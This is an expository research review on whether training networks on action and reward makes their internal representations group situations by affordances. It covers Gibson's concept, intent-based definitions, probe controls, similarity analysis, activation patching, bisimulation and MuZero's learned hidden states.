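# Does training on action and reward organize a model's representations around affordances?

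## What would it mean for a model to represent the world by what can be done in it?

An affordance is something an environment lets an agent do. A floor affords walking, a cup affords grasping, and a web page with a working button affords submitting a form. The term comes from the psychology of vision, and machine-learning researchers use it to ask what a neural network has learned about its surroundings. A network turns every input into a pattern of internal activity, and two inputs can produce similar patterns because they look alike, contain the same objects, call for the same response, or allow the same actions. Some networks learn by predicting recorded data, as a language model does when it predicts the next word of a text. Others learn by acting and receiving rewards for the results. The question is whether learning by action and reward leads a network to group situations by what it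 can do in them, and whether it does so more than learning by prediction alone.

### Gibson's concept

The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance belongs to an environment and an animal taken together. In his first example, the ground supports an animal if it is roughly level, flat, large enough and rigid enough, but how much is enough depends on the animal as well as on physics. The surface of a pond holds up a water bug, but a heavy land animal sinks. A supporting surface at knee height is a seat, whatever its colour or texture, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Similarly, a five-inch cube fits a human hand, but a ten-inch cube is too big.

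Describing a scene by its affordances groups things differently from describing it by objects and appearance. A ledge, a stool and a couch are different kinds of object, but a person can sit on all three. One stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. A person can see through a glass wall but not walk through it, and can walk through a cloth curtain but not see through it. Gibson thought people ordinarily notice what an object offers them, and pick out qualities such as colour, shape and size only when an experimenter asks. Most psychologists of his time assumed that people perceive an object by picking out those qualities.

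Gibson also insisted that needs do not change affordances. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites a person to post a letter only when they have one to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting, and that the person's temporary attraction to it is separate. The same distinction applies to work on neural networks, where researchers can easily confuse the actions that are possible with the action the network will take, or with how good the situation is.

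Gibson would have resisted talk of internal representations, since he held that animals pick up affordances directly from information in the light. But one can keep his concept of affordances without that thesis. His own examples show that an animal can fail to perceive an affordance that exists. When experimenters laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, because they failed to see that it would support them. A network could make the same kind of mistake about affordances when it sorts situations internally.

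### States, actions and intents

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, provides terms for stating this idea formally. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is a move it can attempt there. A transition rule, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. Together, these define a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less.

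When the policy is a neural network, the network receives the state as pixels, text or sensor readings, and each layer computes a list of numbers from that input. These numbers, called activations, make up the network's representation of the input. Comparing the activations for two situations gives a distance between them.

MDPs usually treat every action as available in every state. An agent beside a wall may still choose to walk into it; it just stays where it is. To say that walking into the wall is not an affordance, one needs a test of success, and Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, built theirs on the notion of an intent. An intent Iₐ assigns to each state the outcome that action a should bring about there, expressed as a probability distribution over next states. The action satisfies its intent in state s, to degree ε, if

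d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε.

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In this theory, an affordance is a set of state-action pairs that all pass the test.

Suppose an agent intends to open a door that opens nine times in ten and otherwise sticks. The intended distribution puts all its probability on "open" and the real one puts 0.9 there, so the distance between them is 0.1. Opening the door therefore counts as an affordance at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.05. For a locked door the distance is 1, so opening it counts only at ε = 1, where every action does. The transition rule depends on the agent's body, so the water bug and the land animal get different results when they attempt the same step onto the same pond.

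Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately left reward out of the test so that affordances could carry over between environments with different rewards. Their example is a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach, for whom drinking it would bring a negative reward.

The definition depends on a list of intents, which somebody has to supply. In a grid of cells, the intent "change position" rules out only the moves that run into walls, while "move left" rules out nearly everything else as well. A claim that a network sorts situations by affordance is therefore relative to a choice of intended effects. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this choice explicit. It works with longer actions such as picking up a block, which counts as an affordance when the robot hand is next to the block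 but not when it is across the room. It also extends the theory from a single task to many by separating intents that depend on the robot's build from intents that make sense only within a task. A robot can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or to clear the table, but stacking that block on a blue one is a sensible aim in the first job and perhaps a mistake in the second. The more closely intents are tied to a task, the harder it is to distinguish what is possible from what is useful.

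### What training on action and reward consists of

The phrase "training on action and reward" covers three things, each of which can occur without the others. The network's outputs may be actions that change something in an environment. Its training data may come from its own behaviour. And reward may shape its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Robot policies are mostly trained on actions without reward. They learn by imitation, in which a human or another controller demonstrates a task and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the data as typically pairs of states and actions with no reward attached. Training minimizes −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which penalizes the policy π for giving low probability to the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took in state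 sᵢ. A language model is trained with the same loss, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Imitation learning is therefore predictive training with actions as the targets, and Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) point out that language modelling can be regarded as a case of it.

Demonstrations give a model only partial information about affordances, because they show the action the demonstrator chose but not which other actions would have worked or failed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, supply some of the missing information without adding reward. Their agents are language models that use websites and software tools. At each state in the demonstrations, the model proposes several alternative actions, the researchers' system executes them, and the model trains to predict what happened. For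 example, if the model enters an invalid date while booking a flight, the next state is an error message, which is direct evidence that the page does not allow that action. The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual. This method beat pure imitation across eight environments. Those comparisons measured task success, so they leave open whether the extra data also change which web pages the model treats as alike.

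Game agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have all three ingredients from the start. So do reward-trained language agents, with two complications. First, the agent's action is a whole command, even though the network produces it one token at a time. In the example text game in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent writes "go south", the game executes the command only once it is complete, and the reward attaches to the token that ends the turn. Second, these agents begin as next-token predictors, so a grouping that a researcher finds in one of them may have formed before any training on reward.

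| Network | Outputs are actions | Data from its own behaviour | Reward shapes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | Only by analogy | No | No |
| Imitation-trained robot | Yes | No | No |
| Language agent with early experience | Yes | Partly | No |
| Game agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-trained language agent | Yes | Yes, after pretraining on text | Yes, after pretraining on text |

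A network can also learn from reward without acting itself, by training on a stored log of someone else's actions and their rewards. Here, agentic training means training in which the outputs are actions and rewards for their results shape the weights. A game agent and a next-token predictor differ in every column of the table, and usually in their inputs and architecture too. If the two networks sort situations differently, we therefore can't attribute the difference to reward from that comparison.

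### Encoded versus organized

A network encodes a property if a researcher can recover it from the activations, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on them. The property organizes the network's representation if it also determines which situations have similar activations, which researchers check by comparing distances between many pairs of situations. A network can encode a property that has little effect on these distances.

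*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that learned to report two features of a string of binary digits, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on inputs it had never seen. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for around 5%. When the activations are plotted along their main directions of variation, they form clear clusters by the easy feature, and the hard one has no visible influence. This is partly because features that a network learns first tend to account for more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

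So an agent might encode which actions are available in each state, and rely on that information, while its activations cluster by something else. A successful probe for available actions would therefore not show that the agent's representations are organized around them, and a lack of clustering by available actions would not rule out that the agent uses them.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent moves among three rooms. In room A it can open a door or wait, and opening is best. In room B it can open a door or wait, and waiting is best. In room C it can open, push or wait, and opening is best. Room A has grey walls, and rooms B and C have blue walls.

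Grouping by available actions puts A with B, grouping by chosen action puts A with C, provided the agent acts well, and grouping by wall colour puts B with C. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) note in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that opening a door does not depend on its colour, so an agent that sorted rooms by colour would keep a distinction that doesn't help it open doors. An agent that sorted rooms by chosen action would discard information it might need later. If the rewards changed so that pushing became the best action wherever it was possible, A and C would require different actions, but a network that had merged them could no longer tell them apart.

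Even with three rooms, the result depends on how similarity is measured. Rooms A and B have identical sets of actions, but any two of the three rooms share exactly two actions, so a researcher who just counted shared actions would find no grouping. With only three possible pairings, different criteria can also produce the same grouping. If A and B were worth the same reward, for example, a network that grouped rooms by value would look just like one that grouped them by available actions.

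Two situations can also count as the same in subtler ways. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) contrasts "policy symmetry", which groups situations by chosen action, with "MDP symmetry", which holds when relabelling the states and actions leaves all transitions and rewards unchanged. In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the agent reaches the goal by moving right from the top left cell or up from the bottom right cell. MDP symmetry treats these two cells as the same because they are mirror images, even though their best actions differ. The moves that do not hit a wall also differ: right and down from the top left, up and left from the bottom right.

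There is some evidence that brains group states by the actions available in them. Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026), in *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, taught people a game in which numbers were states and small additions or subtractions were actions. Each number allowed exactly two operations, such as +1 and +2 for one number and −2 and +2 for another. Brain scans showed that activity in the right entorhinal cortex, a region involved in mapping spaces and relations, was more similar for numbers that shared more operations (p = 0.019). The effect survived controls for the distance between states and the size of the steps, but it did not appear in the left entorhinal cortex. It may also have depended on the task, because the probe questions in the scanner asked which transitions were allowed. *Representation of locomotive action affordances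 in human behavior* reports a similar result for ordinary scenes that did not depend on the task. Whatever people did in the scanner, their visual cortex represented possible ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, independently of objects and surface materials.

A fair test for artificial networks would compare two networks with the same architecture and inputs, one trained to act for reward and the other trained to predict. Using pairs of situations that match in appearance, value and best action, it would measure whether each network's representations are closer together when the two situations also allow the same actions than when they allow different ones. It would then check whether that difference is larger in the network trained on reward.

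## How can an affordance representation be told apart from its look-alikes?

If a network produces similar activations for situations that allow the same actions, the shared affordances are only one possible reason. To narrow down the reason, researchers can train a probe on the activations, compare activations across many pairs of situations, retrain the network on a new task to see how it generalizes, or change the activations while the network runs.

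### Probes and their controls

A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and outputs yes if w·h + b is above zero. To look for affordances, a researcher could label several thousand rooms by whether the agent can open a door there, fit w and b on most of them while keeping the network's own weights fixed, and count how many of the remaining rooms the probe classifies correctly. A second probe can use the same activations with labels for whether the agent chooses to open the door. Rooms where the two labels disagree are the informative ones, because in the other rooms a probe for the choice would be indistinguishable from a probe for the affordance.

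A probe may score high only because the label is visible in the input. If every room with a working door has a door in plain view, the probe can succeed by detecting doors, even if the network has learned nothing. The usual check is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) recovered their easy feature, a copy of one input digit, from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

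In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) applied this check to eight language models that read text descriptions of engineering sketches. A probe for whether a whole sketch was under-, well- or over-constrained scored 0.718 to 0.739, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. But probes on untrained copies of the models scored 0.676 to 0.690, so training had added little. Training added much more, 0.174 to 0.220, to the scores for the geometric relation between two parts of a sketch. The researchers also tried to predict these relations from the raw numbers in the input, without a language model. A linear classifier scored only 0.372, but a more flexible method (gradient-boosted trees) reached about 0.70, roughly as good as the probes. The input already contained this information, and pretraining had put it in a form that a linear probe could read.

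A probe can also learn the task by itself, by memorizing which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each word a random label, keep that label whenever the word recurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

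"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trains probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% and a probe with a hidden layer got 97.3%, but on random labels the linear probe got 71.2% and the other got 92.8%. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe's high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0.

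Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, contrary to the method's assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the best strategy on a control task is to memorize the words and guess the most common label for new ones, which makes the task a poor imitation of a real linguistic task. It therefore seems safer to report both selectivity and the untrained baseline than selectivity alone.

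For agents, the control should also account for time. Some actions become available only late in a game, so a probe could predict availability from the number of steps that have passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in the sequence. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position but nothing else about the state. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat it by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

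Accuracy is misleading when an affordance is rare. If pushing is possible in 5% of rooms, a probe that always predicts no is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for rooms with the affordance and one for rooms without it, so this probe scores 50%. Its F1 score is zero. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of yes predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of pushable rooms that the probe identifies. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports overall and balanced accuracies that differ by up to 0.55 on a task of counting open brackets in computer code, where deep nesting was rare. The scores from Liang and colleagues above are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

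### Comparing pairs of situations

A good probe score shows that a network encodes an affordance, but not that the affordance organizes the network's activations. For that, researchers use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. Halvagal and colleagues ran it on every state of a maze. They recorded the activations for each state and subtracted the average over all states, a step called centring. For every pair of states they then computed the cosine similarity,

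cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|),

which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Finally, they compared the mean similarity of pairs that share a label, such as the best action, with the mean over all pairs.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the three rooms from before produce the invented activations (6, 6) for room A, (5, 7) for room B and (1, 2) for room C. Their average is (4, 5), so centring changes them to (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3).

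| Pair | What the two rooms share | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Available actions | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| A and C | Best action | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| B and C | Wall colour | 0.99 | −0.95 |

After centring, the mean over all pairs is −0.37. The pair with the same available actions is well above the mean, at 0.80, and the other two pairs are well below it, so this imaginary network groups rooms by available actions. Without centring, all three rooms would have looked nearly identical, because their activations share a large common component. For a real network, we would also want the same numbers from before training, as Halvagal and colleagues report, because images that look alike can produce similar activations even in an untrained network.

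The three rooms were chosen so that each pair shares just one thing. In real environments, the candidate groupings usually overlap, so it is necessary to count how many pairs they have in common. In the maze, 2.4% of all pairs of states were equivalent by MDP symmetry and 30% shared a best action. Of the MDP-symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network organized purely by MDP symmetry would also show some grouping by action. Grouping by action would not explain grouping by MDP symmetry, because only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were MDP-symmetric. This overlap mattered for the study's main result that one kind of reward-trained agent grouped states by MDP symmetry and another by chosen action.

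It is also hard to tell whether a representation reflects possible actions or only likely ones. In *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, Thornton and Tamir (2024) scanned 28 people as they judged how likely various actions were in various situations, such as waiting or bathing in an elevator. They then tried to rebuild the brain pattern for each situation by adding up the patterns for actions, weighted by how often each occurs there. The sums resembled the right situation slightly more than the wrong ones (p = 0.043) and had a smaller reconstruction error than the pattern for the single most likely action. But the weighted-sum and single-action models did not differ significantly in how well they fit the data (p = 0.066), and a model containing both fit best. Even the weighted sum reflects what people usually do, so an action that is possible but unusual contributes little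 to it.

Similarity analysis can also miss a property that matters to the network, as it would have missed Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature. A weak affordance grouping might mean only that affordances were harder to learn than colours. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of networks without nonlinearities, shows that networks computing the same function can have very different patterns of similarity unless some further constraint fixes the representation. *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) found that networks trained to find different sets of objects differed no more than networks trained on the same objects from different random starting points. A difference between two individual networks is therefore not good evidence that two kinds of training produce different representations.

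### Seeing how a network generalizes

Several groupings may be readable from the same activations, and neither kind of analysis so far shows which one the network would use in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an inductive bias probe. They postulate a set of states, give each state a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set of labeled inputs. They record its answers on other inputs, then repeat the process from the start with new random labels. A single answer shows little because the labels are arbitrary, but if the network treats two inputs as the same state, it should give both the same answer in every round.

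For example, one could fine-tune an agent's network to output 1 in room A and 0 in room C, then check its output in room B. If B keeps getting A's answer as the labels change, the network generalizes by available actions. If B keeps getting C's answer, it generalizes by something that B and C share, such as wall colour.

Vafa and colleagues compute two scores over many pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

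D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Both measures are necessary, since a network that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. The researchers also split the pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. If answers agree more often when the legal moves match, the network is generalizing by what is legal. They found this pattern in models trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. This is close to a direct test of whether a network groups situations by available actions. Its main drawback is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result shows how the network learns from its current weights and is only indirect evidence of how it represents situations now.

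### Changing the activations

The remaining test is to change the activations and see how the behaviour changes. One way to do this, called activation patching, is to copy in activations from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those activations were sufficient to produce that answer in that context.

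To test for an affordance representation, researchers need to predict how the agent's behaviour will change, not just that it will. Suppose an agent receives its current goal as an input. A researcher records the activations that seem to represent "pushing is possible" in room C, then copies them into the agent when it is in room A. If they do represent that pushing is possible, the agent should try to push when pushing would serve its goal, and otherwise behave as before. If they instead represent a decision to push, the agent should try to push whatever its goal. The researcher needs to test more than one goal to distinguish these two possibilities.

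The other way to intervene is to delete something, commonly the direction that a probe uses, by replacing h with h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1. Jiang shows that a network may still need the deleted information even if performance hardly drops, though researchers often conclude that it doesn't. Let y be 1 if a door opens and 0 if not, and suppose the activations contain it twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second with no loss. The network's behaviour won't change if the rest of the network reads the second copy, even though that behaviour depends entirely on y. If the rest of the network reads the first copy instead, its behaviour will collapse, even though y is still in the activations.

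The check is to train a new probe after the deletion. When Jiang did this in small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the new probes recovered the original accuracy in almost every case. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance or 100 directions were gone. On two tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, whereas deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. So the networks did depend on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted. The method removes only information that a linear probe can decode, and a network might still use the same information in a nonlinear form.

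Patching and deletion can also give different results without either being wrong. If two parts of a network each carry an affordance and either is enough to produce the agent's decision, patching either one can change that decision, but deleting either one alone will not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist even in a very simple model.

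A probe can sometimes read information that a model hardly uses. Liang and colleagues' probes identified the relation between two parts of a sketch with scores of 0.683 to 0.725, but the models scored only 0.028 to 0.344 when naming it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used a probe for the state of the board to study game-playing sequence models. The changes in activations that most affected the probe were almost at right angles to those that most affected the predicted move.

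### When similar affordances mean similar next states

The hardest look-alike to exclude is similarity of outcomes. If two rooms allow the same actions and those actions lead to the same places, a network trained only to predict what comes next may represent the rooms similarly. In a sense, such a network may also represent affordances. Vereecken and colleagues represent a state by its possible future outcomes, and point out that this already captures what is possible there. Still, allowing the same actions is different from leading to the same places, and an experiment can separate the two if it includes pairs of rooms that share one property but not the other.

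Eperon and colleagues faced this problem in their brain-imaging study of a number game, described earlier. The game's rules followed a pattern of four states that repeated every five numbers, and the starting point varied between people. In one version, the numbers 21 to 24 were states 1 to 4, and 26 was state 1 again.

| State | Example | Allowed operations | Next numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −2, +2 | 19 (state 4), 23 (state 3) |
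| 2 | 22 | +1, +2 | 23 (state 3), 24 (state 4) |
| 3 | 23 | −2, −1 | 21 (state 1), 22 (state 2) |
| 4 | 24 | −2, +2 | 22 (state 2), 26 (state 1) |

The 57 participants learned by exploring, and by the second day they chose correctly on 88.8% of trials with numbers they had not seen before. The researchers measured how different the brain activity was for each pair of states and correlated this with the number of operations the pair did not share. The correlation passed the significance threshold of 0.025, which allowed for testing two hemispheres, only in the right entorhinal cortex. There was no significant effect in the hippocampus, and a search of the whole brain found none after correction.

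Four states make only six pairs. States 1 and 4 share both operations, states 2 and 3 share none, and the other four pairs share one each. The basic result therefore depends on whether activity was more similar for states 1 and 4 than for states 2 and 3.

Eperon and colleagues did not directly test a grouping by shared successor states. They controlled for a grouping by the size of the operations, ignoring plus and minus signs, and state that it is the exact inverse of a grouping by shared successors. But under the rules in the table, the pairs that share successors are 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the correlation between the two groupings over the six pairs is −0.5, rather than the −1 that an exact inverse would give. This discrepancy does little to weaken the result, because neither of the two decisive pairs has a successor in common, so counting shared successors predicts no difference between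 them.

A brain region that predicted whether the next number would be higher or lower could still produce the same result without representing operations as such. In this game, an operation is the same thing as the distance and direction to the next number. Both successors of state 2 are higher and both successors of state 3 are lower, while states 1 and 4 each have one higher and one lower. Participants' eyes also drifted further right for state 2 than for state 3, but the result held after controlling for gaze position (p = 0.037).

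### Varying only the objective

The fair test proposed earlier compares a reward-trained network with a predictor that has the same architecture and inputs. The two networks should also learn from the same experience, because experience alone can change a network's representations. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, trained agents in a maze of 127 locations. The agents shared an architecture and a predictive objective, and differed only in how often they sought reward instead of exploring. The agents that explored more had representations that followed the maze's layout more closely. A researcher who compared a reward-seeking agent with a predictor trained on exploratory data could therefore mistake an effect of experience for an effect of the objective.

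Recording everything the reward-trained agent experiences and training the predictor on it in the same order would give both networks the same data, but they would still differ in that only the agent acts. One could add a third network that learns from reward without acting. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such pairs of active and passive reward learners on 57 Atari games, with the same architectures and training batches. The passive learner generally failed to learn the game well. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. The main cause seems to be that the active agent rarely tries actions it considers bad, so the passive one misjudges them and can't correct its errors by trying them. Those actions also matter for affordances, because the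 data contain little evidence of whether they would have worked. Making the active agent act at random more often narrowed the gap, so the experiment should include plenty of random actions.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Understanding Representations Pretrained with Auxiliary Losses for Embodied Agent Planning* (2023) compared imitation with several other objectives on the same recorded trajectories, but it measured how well the networks transferred to later tasks, not how they grouped situations. Halvagal and colleagues tested whether their result came from the objective or from how their agents collected data. They added an agent that combined one agent's type of objective with the other's type of data collection, and its representations resembled those of the agent with the same type of objective. However, they compared two ways of learning from reward and did not include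 a purely predictive network.

The measurement would compare matched pairs, as outlined earlier, and average the results over many random starting points. To avoid the ambiguity in the number game, the environment should separate actions from destinations. For instance, doors could lead to different places in different rooms, and a push could sometimes lead to the same place as a door.

It also matters whether the predictor sees the agent's actions. A network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action has to learn what each action does, which comes close to training it on affordances directly. A network that predicts without seeing the action has to learn what usually happens next, which depends on how the agent that collected the data tended to act. If only the predictor without actions grouped situations less by affordance than the reward-trained network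 did, the likely explanation would be the missing information about actions, not the missing reward.

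## What does theory say that reward should preserve and discard?

A policy needs to distinguish two situations only if they call for different actions, and a value estimator only if they differ in expected reward. A network that predicts observations needs to distinguish them if the observations that follow differ in any way, even in the colour of the walls. This suggests that training on reward should leave a network with fewer distinctions than training on prediction, and that the remaining ones should concern action. Reinforcement learning theory supports part of this argument but also provides a strong argument against it.

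### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that gives each state s a label φ(s). An agent that uses the abstraction chooses its actions from the label alone, so, as Vereecken and colleagues prove, it must behave identically in any two states with the same label. The more states an abstraction merges under one label, the coarser it is. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Jong and Stone's policy irrelevance property, which roughly allows states to merge if they have the same optimal action. Policy irrelevance is chosen-action grouping for an agent that acts optimally. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of abstractions with policy irrelevance at the coarse end and bisimulation at the fine end.

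Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a)

Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), with both sums over the states s′ in C.

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Each action must earn the same reward in both states and have the same probability of leading to any given group from both. For example, two rooms that differ only in wall colour are bisimilar. The definition refers to itself, but one can find the groups by starting with all states in one group and splitting any group whose members violate either condition until no group needs splitting.

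Bisimulation keeps enough information to predict the reward from any sequence of actions, but grouping states by their chosen action may not. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, an agent takes action a or action b to reach one of two middle states. Taking a next leads to a different place from each. If an abstraction merges the middle states, the agent can't predict the result of a unless it remembers its previous action. If the agent should do the same thing in both states, it can still act well after merging them, but it has lost information about what its actions do.

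Even bisimulation can discard affordances. Suppose one room has a door that opens onto an empty cupboard and another has a door painted on the wall. If opening the cupboard never affects the agent's rewards, and the rooms are otherwise alike, they are bisimilar. A network that predicts observations would have to distinguish them, because the agent sees something different after trying each door. Training on reward alone pushes a network to keep an affordance only if it affects reward, so in this example a network trained to predict observations is more likely to represent what the agent can do.

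### The two-by-two grid

Bisimulation compares the results of the same action in two states, so it misses cases where the states match only after relabelling the actions. An MDP homomorphism allows for this. In the form that Halvagal and colleagues use, it requires a map g on states and a map h on actions such that

P(s′ | s, a) = P(g(s′) | g(s), h(a))

r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a)).

States that these maps exchange can then merge. This is the precise meaning of MDP symmetry.

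In the two-by-two grid from earlier, suppose reaching the goal at the top right earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving right from the top left cell earns the reward, but moving right from the bottom right cell runs into a wall and earns nothing, so these two cells are not bisimilar. The bottom left cell is not bisimilar to either, because no single move from there earns the reward, so bisimulation merges no cells.

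The homomorphism comes from reflecting the grid across the diagonal from the bottom left to the goal. The reflection swaps the top left cell with the bottom right cell, up with right, and down with left. Every move then matches its mirror image, so the two cells merge. An agent that learns a separate value for each move in each cell now has half as many values to learn.

| Grouping | Cells that merge |
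|---|---|
| Bisimulation | None |
| MDP homomorphism | Top left with bottom right |
| Value | Top left with bottom right |
| Chosen action | Bottom left with top left if the agent starts by moving right, or with bottom right if it starts by moving up |
| Available actions (moves that don't hit a wall) | None |

Both first moves from the bottom left are optimal, so grouping states by chosen action depends on an arbitrary choice between them. Grouping by value and grouping by MDP homomorphism give the same result here, and Halvagal and colleagues attribute the MDP symmetry in their value-learning agent to a similar coincidence in their maze.

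Reward can also add distinctions. Without the goal, all four cells would merge into one group, because rotating the grid and relabelling the moves to match can map any cell onto any other. The goal splits that group into three.

These definitions specify which distinctions an agent doesn't need, but they don't show that training will remove them. A network with spare capacity could act optimally while still encoding the colour of every wall. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal theory of which symmetries a given learning algorithm will produce.

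### MuZero's hidden states

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans well with a model that it learns only from reward and its own search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it without giving it the rules of any game. An encoder network converts the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network computes a policy and a value from each hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero uses the dynamics network to search through possible sequences of actions.

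In training, MuZero starts from a recorded position, applies the next five recorded actions inside its model, and compares its predictions with what happened. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)].

The three terms measure the errors in the predicted reward rₖ, value vₖ and policy pₖ after k steps. The targets are the observed reward uₖ, an estimate zₖ of the total future reward, and the move probabilities πₖ that the search produced. No term compares the hidden state with the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

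This loss is based on value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies, if it predicts the correct total reward for each of those policies from every state. It can be wrong about everything else, so it could treat the cupboard door and the painted door as the same. MuZero matched AlphaZero, a predecessor that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers. An agent can therefore plan very well without being trained to reconstruct what it sees.

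Its hidden states might still contain that information. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where the true state is a car's position and velocity. They plotted the model's four-number hidden states along their main directions of variation. The two-dimensional space of position and velocity was largely recognizable, though stretched in some places and compressed in others. States with similar values were close together, and some states with nearly the same position and velocity but very different values were far apart. So MuZero had kept most of the true state but organized it differently.

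It is hard to tell whether that organization reflects value or dynamics. As de Vries and colleagues point out, MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states a few moves apart usually have similar values. The task is also so simple that most of the true state matters for reward, which makes it a weak test of whether MuZero discards information that doesn't matter for reward.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used five richer games and trained a decoder alongside MuZero to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state. The decoder placed the stones accurately on familiar positions in 9×9 Go and Gomoku. In the Atari games it mostly got the outlines right, but it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and omitted the ball in Breakout. The ball is essential to scoring, so its absence probably doesn't mean that MuZero had discarded it. Omitting something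 so small adds little to the error of a decoder trained to match pixels.

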